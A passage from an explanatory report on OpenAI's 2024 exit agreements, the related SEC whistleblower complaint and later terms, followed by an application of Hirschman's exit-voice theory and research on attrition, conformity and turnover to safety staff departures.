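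| Company may buy out former employees at "fair market value" | Said it had never required a sale at $0; made no promise about other prices |
| Confidentiality terms signed on joining | Still in force |

The emails differed in wording. Saunders pointed out that in some, OpenAI wrote that it "does not intend to enforce the Agreement", which describes its plans but leaves the contract in force. Jeremy Schlatter, who had worked at OpenAI in 2017, received a plainer message releasing him from the ban on criticism. It did not mention the ban on disclosing the agreement, so he wrote to ask whether he could tell people he had been released. Barnes was unsure what legal force an informal email had, because the original agreement allowed changes only in writing signed by both sides.

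Piper was confident that OpenAI had withdrawn the contract widely in practice. About half a dozen former employees who had spoken to her before the change later told her that the company had released them, and she saw no pattern that would have let OpenAI single them out. People who had signed before 2019 did not always get an email but could get a release by asking.

Control over equity sales was the bigger gap. OpenAI's spokesperson told Vox that in the past all former employees could sell at the same price, wherever they now worked, and that the company did not expect to change this. The statement reassured people who had joined a competitor, but it contained no assurance for people who had criticised OpenAI, and it was an expectation rather than a commitment. In late May, one former employee asked whether OpenAI would ever exclude people from tender offers or force them to sell, and he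 told CNBC that he had not yet received an answer.

### Would the clauses have held up in court?

OpenAI withdrew the terms before any court ruled on them. The main argument against them is that a contract requires each side to give the other something of value, called consideration. Employees had already earned their vested units, so OpenAI gave them nothing new in return for lifelong silence. They could also argue that the company surprised them with the terms, because they had agreed to sign a general release, which ordinarily contains no permanent ban on criticism. Barnes wrote in *Non-Disparagement Canaries for OpenAI*, an online discussion among former staff, that she had received legal advice that the whole agreement was unlikely to be enforceable. Chambord Benton-Hayes, a California employment lawyer, told Vox that threatening to take back vested equity was "egregious and unusual".

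Staff had accepted from the start that they would keep their units only if they signed a release, so OpenAI could have argued that the equity was never unconditionally theirs and that letting them keep it was the consideration for signing. It could also have argued that non-disparagement clauses are common in exit deals and that people earning this much could afford a lawyer, though the seven-day deadlines would have weakened the point about lawyers.

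A court would probably have refused to enforce a secret, lifelong ban on criticism in full. OpenAI's power over tender offers looks easier to defend in court. The company could have excluded a critic from selling shares without accusing them of breaking any promise, and the critic would then have had to prove retaliation. The threat could work even if it was unlawful, because someone like Kokotajlo would have had to risk most of his family's wealth on a lawsuit against a company worth about $80 billion to test it.

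### The complaint to the SEC

In June 2024, one or more anonymous whistleblowers filed a complaint against OpenAI with the US Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC). Their lawyers followed up with a letter to the SEC's chairman on 1 July. *OpenAI illegally stopped staff from sharing dangers, whistleblowers say* (The Washington Post, 2024) made the letter public. The complaint concerned OpenAI's employment, severance and confidentiality agreements as well as the exit release.

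The lawyers' firm set out four alleged violations in Kohn, Kohn & Colapinto's *Leaked SEC Whistleblower Complaint Challenges OpenAI on Illegal Non-Disclosure Agreements* (2024):

- The non-disparagement clauses made no exception for reporting securities violations to the SEC.
- Staff needed the company's consent before giving confidential information to federal authorities.
- Staff had to keep the agreements secret, although the agreements themselves broke the law.
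- Staff had to give up the rewards that Congress created for whistleblowers.

When the SEC collects more than $1 million because of a tip, it may pay the whistleblower 10% to 30% of the money.

The central legal claim rested on SEC Rule 21F-17(a), which bars anyone from impeding reports of possible securities violations to the SEC. The rule covers private companies as well as listed ones, according to Whistleblower Network News' *OpenAI Whistleblowers File Complaint with SEC on Illegal NDAs* (2024). A restrictive contract can breach the rule even if the company never enforces it, so OpenAI could not have answered the complaint just by saying it had never cancelled any equity. The SEC had earlier fined the investment firm D. E. Shaw $10 million for confidentiality terms with no exception for whistleblowers, Legal Dive reported.

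The whistleblowers asked the SEC to inspect all of OpenAI's confidentiality agreements, fine the company for each improper one, and make it tell past and current staff about their rights. They wanted penalties even where a company had already corrected its contracts. OpenAI replied that its whistleblower policy protected employees' right to make legally protected disclosures, and that it had removed the non-disparagement terms.

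A victory would have helped safety-concerned staff less than the headlines implied. The SEC's rule protects people who report possible securities violations to the SEC. A researcher who thinks a model is dangerous may have no such violation to report, and the rule would not have given them the right to criticise OpenAI in public.

The whistleblowers' lawyer, Stephen Kohn, said the SEC had responded to the complaint, but The Washington Post could not establish whether the agency had opened an investigation. On 1 August, Senator Grassley (2024), an Iowa Republican, wrote to Altman asking for copies of the revised agreements and details of any SEC investigation since 2023. The SEC does not appear to have announced any action against OpenAI over the contracts, and now looks unlikely to. The agency has given less priority to enforcing this rule, according to *Preparing for AI Whistleblowers* (2026),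 a guide by the law firm Debevoise.

### The terms in 2025 and 2026

No full copy of OpenAI's more recent exit paperwork seems to be public, so most of the evidence comes from how former employees behave. In April 2025, twelve of them opposed OpenAI's restructuring in court under their own names, which would have been very risky under the old terms.

Andrew Ho, a researcher, left OpenAI in July 2026 after eight months. The next morning, he wrote on X that the leading AI companies were overvalued and advised his former colleagues to sell their equity if they could. *'I'm just stuck'* (Roytburg, 2026) reports that he still had about $700,000 in OpenAI shares. The 2024 clause would almost certainly have covered a public warning that the company's value might halve. Either OpenAI no longer asks departing staff to agree to such a clause, or Ho did not fear the consequences of breaking or refusing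 it.

A researcher named Coxon went further that September when he resigned from Anthropic and warned that AI's own developers sincerely think it "could kill us all" by 2030. Axios' *Scoop* (2026) reported that he still held equity in OpenAI, his previous employer. His warning was about the whole industry, so it is weaker evidence about OpenAI's terms than Ho's post.

Two other changes reduced the company's leverage. Fortune (2025) reported that in December 2025 OpenAI ended a restriction on when new employees' equity vests. That should make it harder to put a new hire in the position Aschenbrenner described, close to a large sum but not yet able to collect it. OpenAI also updated its whistleblower policy (Drew, *OpenAI One-Ups Anthropic with New Whistleblower Policy*).

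Former employees still cannot always sell their shares when they want to. Ho said he could not legally sell his until OpenAI had gone public and a further waiting period had passed. The company, by then valued at $852 billion, filed confidentially to go public in June 2026, according to CBS News' *OpenAI says it filed confidential IPO*. Once former employees can sell on the open market, OpenAI's choice of who may join a tender offer will matter much less to them. Until then, that choice affects far larger sums than in May 2024, because the company's valuation has risen about tenfold.

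## What does Hirschman's theory of exit, voice and loyalty predict?

Most organisations get worse at some point, through carelessness, bad decisions or a change of aims, and many could recover. In *Exit, Voice, and Loyalty* (1970), the economist Albert Hirschman asked what leads them to recover. He looked at the people who depend on a declining organisation, such as a firm's customers or a party's members, and divided their possible responses into two kinds.

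Exit means leaving, as when customers buy elsewhere, members resign or employees quit. Voice means trying to change the organisation instead, by anything from a private conversation with a manager to a public campaign. Managers learn from both. When sales fall or staff leave, they can see that something is wrong, and the loss keeps harming the organisation until they fix the problem, but they may have to guess the cause. A complaint usually includes the cause, but complaining takes time and sometimes ends a career, and managers can ignore a complaint more easily than a financial loss.

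Hirschman thought a firm did best with a mixture of alert customers, whose departure warns managers of trouble they might otherwise miss, and inert ones, whose money keeps the firm from collapsing before managers can repair it. Economists had mostly studied exit, and political scientists had mostly studied voice. Hirschman asked how each affects the other, and feared that easy exit would "atrophy the development of the art of voice".

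### Why the best critics leave first

Hirschman's idea came from Nigeria's state railways, which in the 1960s were losing long-distance freight to trucks. They were losing even peanuts, a bulky crop grown hundreds of miles from the ports, which trains should have carried more cheaply. The railways did not improve in response, though economists would expect competition to make them do so, and Hirschman gave two reasons. The government covered the railways' losses, so lost revenue did not much worry the managers. And the shippers who minded bad service most, who would have fought hardest for improvements if they'd had no alternative, had already moved to trucks.

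Hirschman saw the same danger in state schools. When a school gets worse, the parents who care most about education are the first to pay for a private one, so the school loses the people most likely to force it to improve.

A fall in quality can first drive away the customers who valued the product most, because they notice the decline sooner and mind it more, whereas a price rise first drives away those who were barely willing to buy. But the customers who care most about quality need somewhere better to go. Parents at the best private school in town have no better alternative, so they stay and complain when its quality falls.

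Hirschman argued that a lazy monopoly may welcome a little competition because it draws away the most troublesome customers. He noted that Latin American rulers had long encouraged their opponents to go into exile. Letting critics leave is easier than answering them if the government can survive without them.

### Loyalty and the price of leaving

Loyalty is an attachment to the organisation, and it delays exit. Loyal members put up with a decline for longer than others would, and because they expect to stay for a while, they have more reason to try to reverse it. Hirschman thought this loyalty typically rested on the hope that somebody, not necessarily the member, could put things right, rather than on blind faith.

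Loyalty helps most when members can still leave. Managers have little reason to bargain with someone who will stay whatever happens, but a long-serving member who threatens to leave unless something changes has both a stake in the outcome and leverage. The possibility of exit therefore weakens voice by giving people an alternative to it, but also strengthens the voice of anyone who stays long enough to use it as a threat.

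Some organisations punish members who leave, as a gang may by killing a deserter or a church by shunning one. Hirschman pointed out that severe penalties for leaving deprive members of their most effective means of influence, the threat to leave. People are unlikely to threaten something they are afraid to do, and the organisation may punish the threat as well as the act. Members who cannot leave may still speak up, but they have less leverage.

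A difficult entry has a different effect. Psychologists had found that people who went through an unpleasant initiation liked the group more afterwards, apparently because they did not want to have suffered for nothing. Hirschman suggested that such members would be slow to admit that the organisation was getting worse, but unusually active in trying to save it once they could no longer deny the decline. He designed an experiment with two psychologists to test this, but it remains a hypothesis in the book.

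The political theorist Brian Barry objected in 1974 that loyalty need not lead to voice, because a loyal member may suffer in silence.

### When leaving does not get you out

Hirschman pointed out that nobody can fully exit an organisation that produces what economists call a public good or a public evil, something whose effects nobody in the community can avoid. Unlike a customer who changes toothpaste, a parent who moves a child from a state school to a private one is still affected by the state schools, because the family lives among people educated there. Someone deciding whether to resign from such an organisation therefore has to ask whether it will behave worse without them, because they will bear the consequences either way.

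As an organisation gets more dangerous, its doubters think more strongly that somebody sensible must remain inside to prevent the worst, which gives them a respectable reason to stay. Hirschman knew that this reasoning is often an excuse for opportunism, but he thought it could be right in the case of the great powers, which were capable of ultimate harm. He wrote that the world needed "a measure of spinelessness" among its more enlightened officials, so that some would still have influence when a disastrous crisis came.

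His example of how this goes wrong was the Vietnam War. Several senior officials in Lyndon Johnson's administration had doubts about escalating the war, but none resigned in public protest. Hirschman relied on a 1968 account by James Thomson, an East Asia specialist who had worked in the White House. Each doubter stayed, and avoided pressing too hard, in order to be effective later. The administration also gave dissent a recognised place. George Ball, the under secretary of state, became the official devil's advocate, and Johnson would greet his aide Bill Moyers as "Mr. Stop-the-Bombing". The doubters felt they had done their duty, their colleagues felt they had heard the other side, and everyone knew in advance what the doubters would say. The doubters had also made it plain that they would not resign, so they could no longer use the threat that might have made people listen.

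Hirschman's two judgments conflict. Enlightened officials should stay so that they are in place if a crisis comes, but officials who are certain to stay lose their influence before it arrives. He offered no rule for deciding between the two, but he held that someone who leaves over a public evil should leave loudly and keep fighting it from outside, because a quiet resignation gives up an insider's influence and gains nothing in return.

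### East Germany changes the theory

For four decades East Germany looked like good evidence for the original theory. Even after the Berlin Wall went up, at least 10,000 people a year moved to West Germany, where they became citizens automatically and already spoke the language. The regime pushed some of its most vocal opponents to leave, and the country stayed quiet while discontent kept breaking out in neighbouring states. Protest was also especially dangerous in East Germany, as the Soviet Union had shown by crushing an uprising in 1953. And the country had no independent institution like Poland's Catholic Church to shelter an opposition.

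In 1989 Hungary opened its border with the West, and tens of thousands of East Germans left through it. Hirschman's theory implied that protest at home would fade as discontented people left, but it grew until the regime fell. Detlef Pollack, a sociologist in Leipzig who watched the protests, wrote that they contradicted the theory insofar as it treated exit and voice as working against each other. In *Exit, Voice, and the Fate of the German Democratic Republic*, Hirschman (1993) accepted that the two had worked "hand in glove" and tried to explain why.

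Hirschman's main explanation was that the government's failure to stop the flight exposed a general loss of authority, which suggested that it might also be unable to punish protesters. Other writers added that people who had kept quiet for years could now see how many of their neighbours had been unhappy too, and so expected others to protest with them. The departures also upset people who were attached to the country and wanted to stay. In Leipzig, would-be emigrants shouted that they wanted to leave, and other demonstrators answered "we're staying here". Activists later told him that this could mean "we stay although we don't like it" or "you won't get rid of us".

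In a 2003 study, Steven Pfaff and Hyojoung Kim compared emigration and protest across East German localities. They found that protest increased with emigration up to a point, then declined as emigration rose further. Moderate emigration alarms and informs those who remain, but heavy emigration removes the people who would have organised protests. Pfaff's *Exit-Voice Dynamics and the Collapse of East Germany* (2006) bases a broader account of the revolution on this relationship.

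Leonard Schoppa's study of policy change in Japan found that reform was most likely when exit was either small, so that plenty of people remained to complain, or so large that it hurt by itself. In between, the organisation had lost many of its critics, but their departure did not yet hurt it. This is nearly the opposite of the curve for protest, so more protest does not necessarily bring more reform.

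### Employees who do none of these things

Hirschman wrote mostly about customers, members and citizens. Researchers who applied his theory to the workplace noticed that unhappy employees often neither leave nor complain, but come in late and stop trying. Caryl Rusbult and colleagues had described this response, which they called neglect, in troubled romantic relationships in 1982. A year later, Dan Farrell showed that it applied to work too. He had people judge how similar various reactions to a bad job were, and found that the reactions differed in how active and how constructive they were. Exit is active and destructive of the relationship, voice is active and constructive, loyalty is passive and constructive, and neglect is passive and destructive. In this scheme loyalty is a response in its own right, waiting patiently for things to improve, whereas in Hirschman's book it was a feeling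 that affected the choice between exit and voice.

In 1988 Rusbult, Farrell and two colleagues tested what leads employees to choose exit, voice, loyalty or neglect, in three studies that used different methods. People who had been satisfied with their jobs before the trouble began, or had invested a lot in them, were more inclined to voice and loyalty and less to exit and neglect. Good alternative jobs encouraged both exit and voice, since an employee with another offer has less to lose by annoying the boss.

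Michael Withey and William Cooper got less clear results in 1989. In two studies that followed employees over time, they tested whether the drawbacks of each response, its chance of success and the attractiveness of the workplace would predict what people did. Exit and neglect were fairly predictable, but voice was hard to predict, possibly because its success depends on how other people react. The employees they classed as loyal seemed more like people who felt trapped than patient supporters, roughly as Barry had suspected.

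The economists Richard Freeman and James Medoff found better support for the trade-off between exit and voice in American workplaces. Unionised workers, who had an organised way to complain, quit less often than similar non-union workers, even at the same pay. Unions change many other things about a job, so this suggests but doesn't prove that voice reduces exit. The overall evidence is mixed. Keith Dowding and colleagues reviewed three decades of research in 2000 and found the empirical support for Hirschman's claims disappointing.

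### A formal version

The confusion arises partly because "exit strengthens voice" can mean either that exit makes people more likely to speak up or that it gets them more when they do. *A Formal Model of Exit and Voice* (Gehlbach, 2006) separates the two meanings with a simple game between an organisation's leaders and members.

The leaders set a policy *x* between 0 and 1. Members receive *x* and leaders receive 1 − *x*. If the members leave, they get *M* and the leaders get *L*. *M* and *L* add up to less than 1, so both sides could do better by staying together. Before the leaders set the policy, members can organise, which reduces their payoff by *w*.

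If members don't organise, the leaders make them a take-it-or-leave-it offer of exactly *M*, just enough to stop them leaving. Members who organise can bargain, and the two sides split the gain from staying together equally, which gives members (1 + *M* − *L*)/2. Organising is therefore worthwhile only if *w* is less than (1 − *M* − *L*)/2.

| Members' payoff from leaving (*M*) | Leaders' payoff if they leave (*L*) | Members get if silent | Members get if organised | Gain from organising |
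|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | 0.2 | 0.2 | 0.5 | 0.3 |
| 0.6 | 0.2 | 0.6 | 0.7 | 0.1 |
| 0.2 | 0 | 0.2 | 0.6 | 0.4 |

Suppose organising in itself leaves members 0.2 worse off. In the first row, members still organise. In the second, they have a much better alternative elsewhere, so the leaders already have to treat them well and the members stay silent. They end up with 0.6, compared with 0.3 in the first row after subtracting the 0.2. Good outside options can therefore reduce voice and still increase influence. In the third row, the members' alternative is as poor as in the first, but their departure would hurt the leaders more, so they have more to gain by organising.

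Gehlbach gives the example of Russian workers in the 1990s, many of whom quietly accepted long delays in their wages. The delays were concentrated at firms that dominated their local labour market and so had little to fear from people quitting. Workers could also foresee that organising would gain them little.

The model also clarifies the argument about loyalty. If loyalty makes leaving painful, it lowers *M* and acts as a tax on exit. Members may then speak up more, but they are worse off because leaders can offer them less. If loyalty makes people feel responsible for improving the place, it lowers *w* and acts as a subsidy to voice, which can benefit members. Gehlbach proposes telling the two apart by how leaders treat loyal members, with poor treatment suggesting that loyalty is acting as a tax on exit.

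If leaders can change how hard exit and voice are for members, they always gain by making voice harder, not counting the resources they use to suppress it. They may or may not want to make exit harder, because blocking exit lets them treat members worse but also makes members more likely to organise.

Gehlbach's model clarifies the logic of Hirschman's theory but does not test it. Its members are identical and everyone knows everyone else's preferences, so nobody leaves in equilibrium. The model therefore cannot represent the most alert members leaving first or their colleagues learning from their departure. Gehlbach lists both among its omissions.

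### Who should leave OpenAI first

The railway example suggests that the employees most worried about catastrophe risk would leave first, provided they had somewhere good to go, and that those who remained would complain less on average. The argument about public evils suggests the opposite, because nobody can escape an AI catastrophe by resigning from the company that might cause it. The most worried employees therefore also have the strongest reason to stay.

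Whether very worried employees stay and object or leave probably depends on whether they still think objecting might work. The theory then predicts that the first to leave will be those who are very worried and have little faith left in voice. Kokotajlo fits this well. Brundage fits less well, since he still recommended working at OpenAI to most people. The prediction would be wrong if those who left were no more worried than the safety-concerned colleagues who stayed, or had just as much confidence in the company's leaders.

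### What a penalty on criticism should do

Hirschman recommended that people who resign over a public evil criticise the organisation after they leave. OpenAI's exit agreement discouraged this. The closest parallel in his work is East Germany, where the regime made exit easy for dissidents but kept voice dangerous.

Such a penalty should lead people to leave quietly, so managers would still notice that they were losing staff but would learn less about why. It should also weaken the threat to resign and explain why in public, because an employee with a large sum at stake could not easily make that threat believable. Employees who knew about the penalty might object more before they left, when it did not yet apply. OpenAI kept the terms secret, so most staff could not adjust in this way.

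If the threatened penalty discouraged criticism, former employees should have criticised the company more after it withdrew the threat. This test is imperfect because the dispute over the agreement, later lawsuits and the company's greater fame also gave them reasons to talk. If Barnes was right that confidentiality and professional caution were larger obstacles, the increase should have been modest.

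### When departures should make colleagues louder

If East Germany is a guide, departures encourage voice when colleagues can see them, understand the reasons and discover that others share their doubts, and when enough people remain to act together. The departures from OpenAI in May 2024 met most of these conditions. Leike was senior, left suddenly and explained his reasons publicly. Colleagues would have learned much less from a slow series of unexplained resignations over the same period.

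The effect of the departures also depends on the share of the group that left. The first departures were a small loss for the company as a whole, and a small loss can alert people without weakening them. The safety staff lost a far larger share of their number, which may have removed the colleagues who would have written the memo or called the meeting. The most likely pattern is therefore a burst of objections soon after the May resignations, with support from outside the safety teams, followed by a decline as more of the organisers left. Continued growth in open dissent from the safety staff through the autumn would count against this prediction.

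This is an analogy with a dictatorship in its last weeks, and part of the mechanism may not apply to OpenAI. East Germans concluded from the exodus that the state had become too weak to punish them. OpenAI's staff had no similar reason to think their leaders were losing power, and after November 2023 they had some reason to think their leaders were gaining it.

### What a rival employer should do

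Anthropic gave OpenAI's safety researchers an alternative, as trucks did for Nigerian shippers. It was ready to hire them and was arguably a better place for people with their concerns. It also weakened the argument for staying, because a researcher could leave and still work on the same danger. The theory therefore predicts more exit, and fewer of the arguments inside OpenAI that people have only when they can't easily leave.

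A rival ready to hire OpenAI's staff should also help those who stay, because they can credibly threaten to leave. Rusbult and colleagues found that employees with good alternatives were more willing to speak up. In Gehlbach's model, the result also depends on how much the leaders mind losing them. OpenAI's leaders would mind losing a researcher who could improve a competitor's models, but they may be relieved to lose a policy adviser whose objections delay product launches. In that case the competitor rids them of a critic, as exile did for Latin American rulers. On this reasoning, technical safety researchers should have had more influence over OpenAI than governance staff with equally strong concerns, and the company should have tried harder to keep the researchers.

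### Where the theory fits badly

Hirschman assumed that people broadly agree on what counts as decline, as rail passengers do about late trains. At OpenAI, employees who cared mainly about new products, revenue or progress towards AGI could think the company was improving in 2024. They had no reason for exit or voice, so their silence is not evidence that the mechanism had failed.

Employees also differ from customers. They help make the thing they object to, so staying may trouble their conscience in a way that using a bad railway does not. They depend on the organisation for income, references and friends, and managers can punish them for complaining. Most importantly for OpenAI, an employer can replace departing critics with people who like its direction, whereas the Nigerian railways could not replace lost shippers with more patient ones. Such hiring shifts the average opinion of the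 staff even if no individual changes their mind.

The biggest gap in the theory concerns the beliefs of people who stay. Apart from his remarks on initiation, Hirschman mostly took people's judgments of the organisation as given and asked what they would do about them. A researcher who stopped raising objections at OpenAI in the summer of 2024 might have been afraid, discouraged, or newly persuaded that the company was right. In Hirschman's theory, all three cases count as an absence of voice.

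## What happens to the views of people whose colleagues leave?

When people leave a group, its average opinion can shift even if nobody who remains has changed their mind, because the leavers may have held different views from the rest. Those who stay may also lose an ally, look for reasons to justify staying, or take the departures as a warning. They may also keep their views but stop voicing them. Psychologists and management researchers have studied each of these effects, mostly in ordinary workplaces and laboratories, and they don't all work in the same direction.

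### Losing the people at one end

Selective attrition is a change in a group's average view caused by people with one view leaving more often than others. In a hypothetical safety team of 30, ten people put the risk of catastrophe at 40%, ten at 20% and ten at 5%. Hirschman's railway example suggests that the most worried would be the most likely to leave.

| Estimate of catastrophe risk | Team before | Leavers | Stayers |
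|---|---|---|---|
| 40% | 10 | 9 | 1 |
| 20% | 10 | 4 | 6 |
| 5% | 10 | 1 | 9 |
| Average estimate | 21.7% | 31.8% | 12.8% |

The average falls by almost nine percentage points and the median drops from 20% to 5%, though nobody has changed their mind. A manager who surveyed the team before and after the departures, without tracking individuals, might conclude that people had become less worried.

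The size of the fall depends on how many people leave and how unusual they are:

fall in average = (leavers ÷ stayers) × (leavers' average − original average)

The team's average falls by 14/16 × (31.8 − 21.7), or about 8.9 points. If the team belongs to a company of 1,500 people whose average estimate is 10%, the same 14 departures lower the company's average by 14/1,486 × (31.8 − 10), or about 0.2 points. Selective attrition can therefore substantially change the average opinion in a small team without noticeably changing it in the whole company.

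Hiring can add to the effect. If the team replaces its 14 leavers with people who put the risk at 5%, its average falls further, to 9.2%, again without anyone changing their mind.

The psychologist Benjamin Schneider built a general theory of organisations, the attraction-selection-attrition model, on this kind of sorting. In *The People Make the Place* (1987), he argued that an organisation attracts people who like its goals, selects those who seem to fit, and loses those who turn out not to. Over time the staff become more alike, which makes cooperation easier, but Schneider worried that such an organisation would be slow to notice when it needed to change.

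In 1998 Schneider and three colleagues tested the model's main prediction with personality data on about 13,000 managers in 142 American organisations. Managers within an organisation were more alike than managers in general. This fits the model, but data from a single point in time can't show whether the misfits left or never joined. Susan Jackson and colleagues had earlier followed the top management teams of 93 bank holding companies for four years, and found higher turnover in the more mixed teams. But they measured differences in things like age, education and career history, not in opinions.

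The attrition part of the theory seems fairly weak in ordinary jobs. In 2005 Amy Kristof-Brown and colleagues pooled studies of how well employees fitted their organisations and found a correlation of only about −0.14 between fit and actually leaving. Most people who dislike their employer's values stay anyway, because they need the job or like their colleagues. Safety researchers had a more specific objection to their employer and could easily find other work, so the relationship is probably stronger among them, but no study has measured it.

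### Do believers really grow more fervent when the doubters go?

People interested in AI risk often discuss selective attrition as "evaporative cooling", a name that comes from *Evaporative Cooling of Group Beliefs* (Yudkowsky, 2007). Eliezer Yudkowsky, a writer and researcher on AI risk, borrowed it from physics, where the fastest atoms in a trapped gas escape and those left behind are colder on average. He used it to explain why cults seem to become more fanatical after a failed prophecy or a scandal. He argued that the least convinced members leave first, which raises the average level of belief and removes the people who had been restraining the others, so the remaining members can push one another further.

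Yudkowsky offered this as an alternative to the usual explanation, cognitive dissonance, which is the discomfort of holding beliefs that conflict with each other or with one's own actions. *When Prophecy Fails* (1956), by the psychologists Leon Festinger, Henry Riecken and Stanley Schachter, made that explanation famous. They and their paid observers had joined a small group around Dorothy Martin, a Chicago-area housewife who predicted that a flood would devastate North America on 21 December 1954 and that flying saucers would rescue her followers. According to the book, when neither came, the committed members believed more firmly and began to seek converts.

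The account in *When Prophecy Fails* now looks badly wrong. *Debunking “When Prophecy Fails”* (Kelly, 2025) uses newly unsealed papers from Festinger's archive to show that the group had been recruiting energetically for months before the predicted date. Martin soon told a UFO magazine that she hadn't really expected a flying saucer to pick her up, and the group dissolved. Later followers compiled 24 volumes of her teachings, none of which defends the prediction.

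The researchers had also interfered. Members called Riecken "Brother Henry" and treated him as a spiritual authority. After the saucers failed to appear, he pressed members to admit the failure, went outside, and came back announcing that his doubts had gone. Only then did Martin write the message explaining that the flood had been called off because of the group's goodness.

Studies of other groups give the idea little more support. Kelly cites two that found failed predictions reduced recruiting by the Jehovah's Witnesses, one of Yudkowsky's own examples. A study of a Baha'i group found that a failed prediction of apocalypse reduced its size, conviction and enthusiasm. Scholars may have overestimated how often such groups survive because groups that have fallen apart are hard to study. The religion scholar J. Gordon Melton gave five examples of survival in an influential review, but two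 of the groups had disintegrated immediately, a third lost many members, and Kelly could not verify what became of a fourth.

So the pattern Yudkowsky set out to explain is probably much rarer than he thought. Even so, the average view in any group shifts when the people who leave hold different views, on average, from those who stay. But his further claim, that the people who remain become more extreme once the moderates have gone, needs separate evidence. The Baha'i case counts against it, since losing doubters should have left the rest of that group more convinced on average.

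### Losing an ally

Better evidence for that further claim comes from experiments on conformity. In the 1950s, the psychologist Solomon Asch asked students to say aloud which of three lines was the same length as a fourth. People working alone almost never got it wrong. In the experiment, everyone in the room except one student was working for Asch, and in 12 of the 18 rounds they all gave the same wrong answer. The real subjects went along with them in about 37% of those rounds.

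When just one of Asch's helpers gave the right answer, subjects made only about a quarter as many errors. A dissenter whose answer was even further from the truth than the majority's also reduced the error rate, to 9%. Subjects were evidently responding to the break in unanimity as much as to support for the right answer.

Asch then tested what happened when subjects lost their ally. In one version, the ally answered correctly for six rounds and then joined the majority, and subjects began to conform about as often as people who had never had an ally. In another, the ally left the room, supposedly for an appointment with the dean, and subjects' errors also rose, but by less.

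Asch's subjects conformed more after their helper changed sides than after he left the room. If that result carries over, it is worse for the remaining dissenters when a colleague drops an objection and stays than when one resigns over it. Sutskever may therefore have done more to isolate any remaining doubters by changing sides in November 2023 than by resigning the following May.

Axel Franzen and Sebastian Mader repeated the line experiment in 2023 and found that subjects still conformed 33% of the time. They also tested political opinions, which are closer to the question of AI risk because they have no obviously correct answer, and subjects conformed 38% of the time. But these experiments measure what people say more than what they think. Many of Asch's subjects told him afterwards that they had known the majority was wrong, and subjects conformed much less when they could write their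 answers privately.

Discussion can also change private views. *Extremism and Social Learning* (Glaeser and Sunstein, 2007) describes group polarisation, in which people who talk to one another end up with a more extreme version of the view they already leaned towards.

David Schkade, Cass Sunstein and Reid Hastie tested this in Colorado in 2005. They recruited about 60 people from Boulder, a liberal city, and Colorado Springs, a conservative one, and put them in ten groups, each from a single city. The groups discussed affirmative action, civil unions for same-sex couples and a treaty on global warming, spending about 15 minutes on each. Each person recorded their opinions anonymously before and after the discussions.

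The Boulder groups became more liberal on all three questions and the Colorado Springs groups more conservative. On the climate treaty, the conservatives went from roughly neutral to strongly opposed. Many groups had a fair amount of internal disagreement at first, but most of it disappeared. Since the ratings were anonymous, people were probably not just trying to please the group, but the experiment doesn't show whether their new opinions lasted beyond the day.

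Selective attrition can start this process. Glaeser and Sunstein argue that people give too much weight to what others say when the group is unrepresentative or when its members all rely on the same information. In the invented team, 20 of the original 30 members put the risk at 20% or less. After the departures, 15 of the remaining 16 do. A stayer who notices that almost everyone on the team now agrees may treat this as new evidence that the risk is modest, forgetting that the agreement mostly reflects who left.

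Whether those who stay become more or less worried depends on whom they talk to. A small group of worried researchers who keep meeting could become more worried, even if the group is less worried than it used to be, because its members still lean that way. If the company breaks up the group and spreads its members among product teams, each will mostly hear from colleagues who lean the other way and may be the only dissenter on the team. On this evidence, OpenAI's decisions to dissolve Superalignment and AGI Readiness could have affected the views of those who stayed as much as the resignations did.

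### Finding reasons to stay

When a friend resigns, those who remain face the awkward question of why they are still there. One way to answer it is to decide that the job is better than they had thought.

In *When friends leave* (1985), David Krackhardt and Lyman Porter asked employees at three fast-food restaurants who their friends were and how satisfied and committed they felt, then asked again after some of the staff had quit. The closer those who stayed had been to those who left, the more their satisfaction and commitment tended to rise.

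The result fits the idea that people justify their choices, but it has at least two other explanations. The leavers may have been the ones who complained most, so their friends heard fewer complaints afterwards. Or people who lost friends and came to dislike the job may have quit before the second survey, which would make this another case of selective attrition. The study was also small and looked at low-paid restaurant work with high turnover. It measured how people felt about their jobs, and deciding that a restaurant is a nice place to work is a much smaller change of mind than deciding that a technology is unlikely to kill people.

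Other studies found that departures made the people who stayed unhappier. *Network Perceptions and Turnover in Three Organizations* (2010), a book chapter about turnover at three fast-food restaurants, cites a case study of an organisation in crisis where turnover had a potentially devastating effect on the attitudes of those who remained. In research on layoffs, Joel Brockner and colleagues found that the remaining employees reacted worst when they identified with the people who had lost their jobs and thought the employer had compensated them badly. This may be the closer parallel to OpenAI in May 2024, when employees learned about the exit agreements.

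Money complicates the prediction. In 1959 Festinger and James Carlsmith had students spend an hour on very dull tasks, then paid them either $1 or $20 to tell the next student that the tasks were fun. The students who got $1 later rated the tasks 1.35 on average, on a scale from −5 to +5, and those who got $20 rated them −0.05. The usual interpretation is that $20 was enough to justify lying, whereas the students who got $1 had to persuade themselves that they hadn't really lied.

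By this logic, OpenAI's staff had less need than restaurant workers to change their beliefs, since their unvested equity gave them a strong financial reason to stay. But someone who joined to prevent a catastrophe may not want to admit to staying for the money. They could justify staying by believing that OpenAI is more careful than its rivals, that the risk is lower than the leavers think, or that somebody sensible has to remain. Hirschman worried about the last of these justifications, which a person can adopt without becoming any less afraid of AI.

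Dissonance theory is less well supported than textbooks once implied. In 2024 David Vaidis and colleagues at 39 laboratories, with almost 4,900 participants, repeated a standard experiment in which people write an essay against their own opinion. The theory predicts that people who feel free to refuse will change their opinion more than people who are told to write the essay, but the experiment didn't find this difference. Both groups moved somewhat towards the position they had defended, so arguing for a position may change people's minds whether or not they feel free to refuse. A researcher who spends a year explaining to friends why it is right to stay at OpenAI could come to believe it in the same way.

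### Taking a departure as a warning

The effects described so far would make a group less worried after its most worried members leave, or at least less inclined to show it. But a resignation also gives the remaining staff information. If a well-informed colleague with a lot to lose resigns, those who stay have some reason to ask what that colleague knows, and they may become more worried or leave too.

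Management researchers call the spread of resignations "turnover contagion." In *Turnover Contagion* (2009), Felps, Mitchell and colleagues studied it at two American companies. They measured employees' job embeddedness and then checked who had quit. Job embeddedness combines how well people fit their job and community, how many ties they have there, and how much they would give up by leaving.

The larger sample covered 8,663 employees in 1,037 departments of a hospitality firm that ran golf courses, clubs and resorts. Over the next 18 months, 2,001 of them left voluntarily. People were more likely to quit if their coworkers were less embedded, even after the researchers accounted for the person's own embeddedness, satisfaction, commitment, age and length of service, and for local unemployment. Coworkers' average satisfaction and commitment did not help predict who left.

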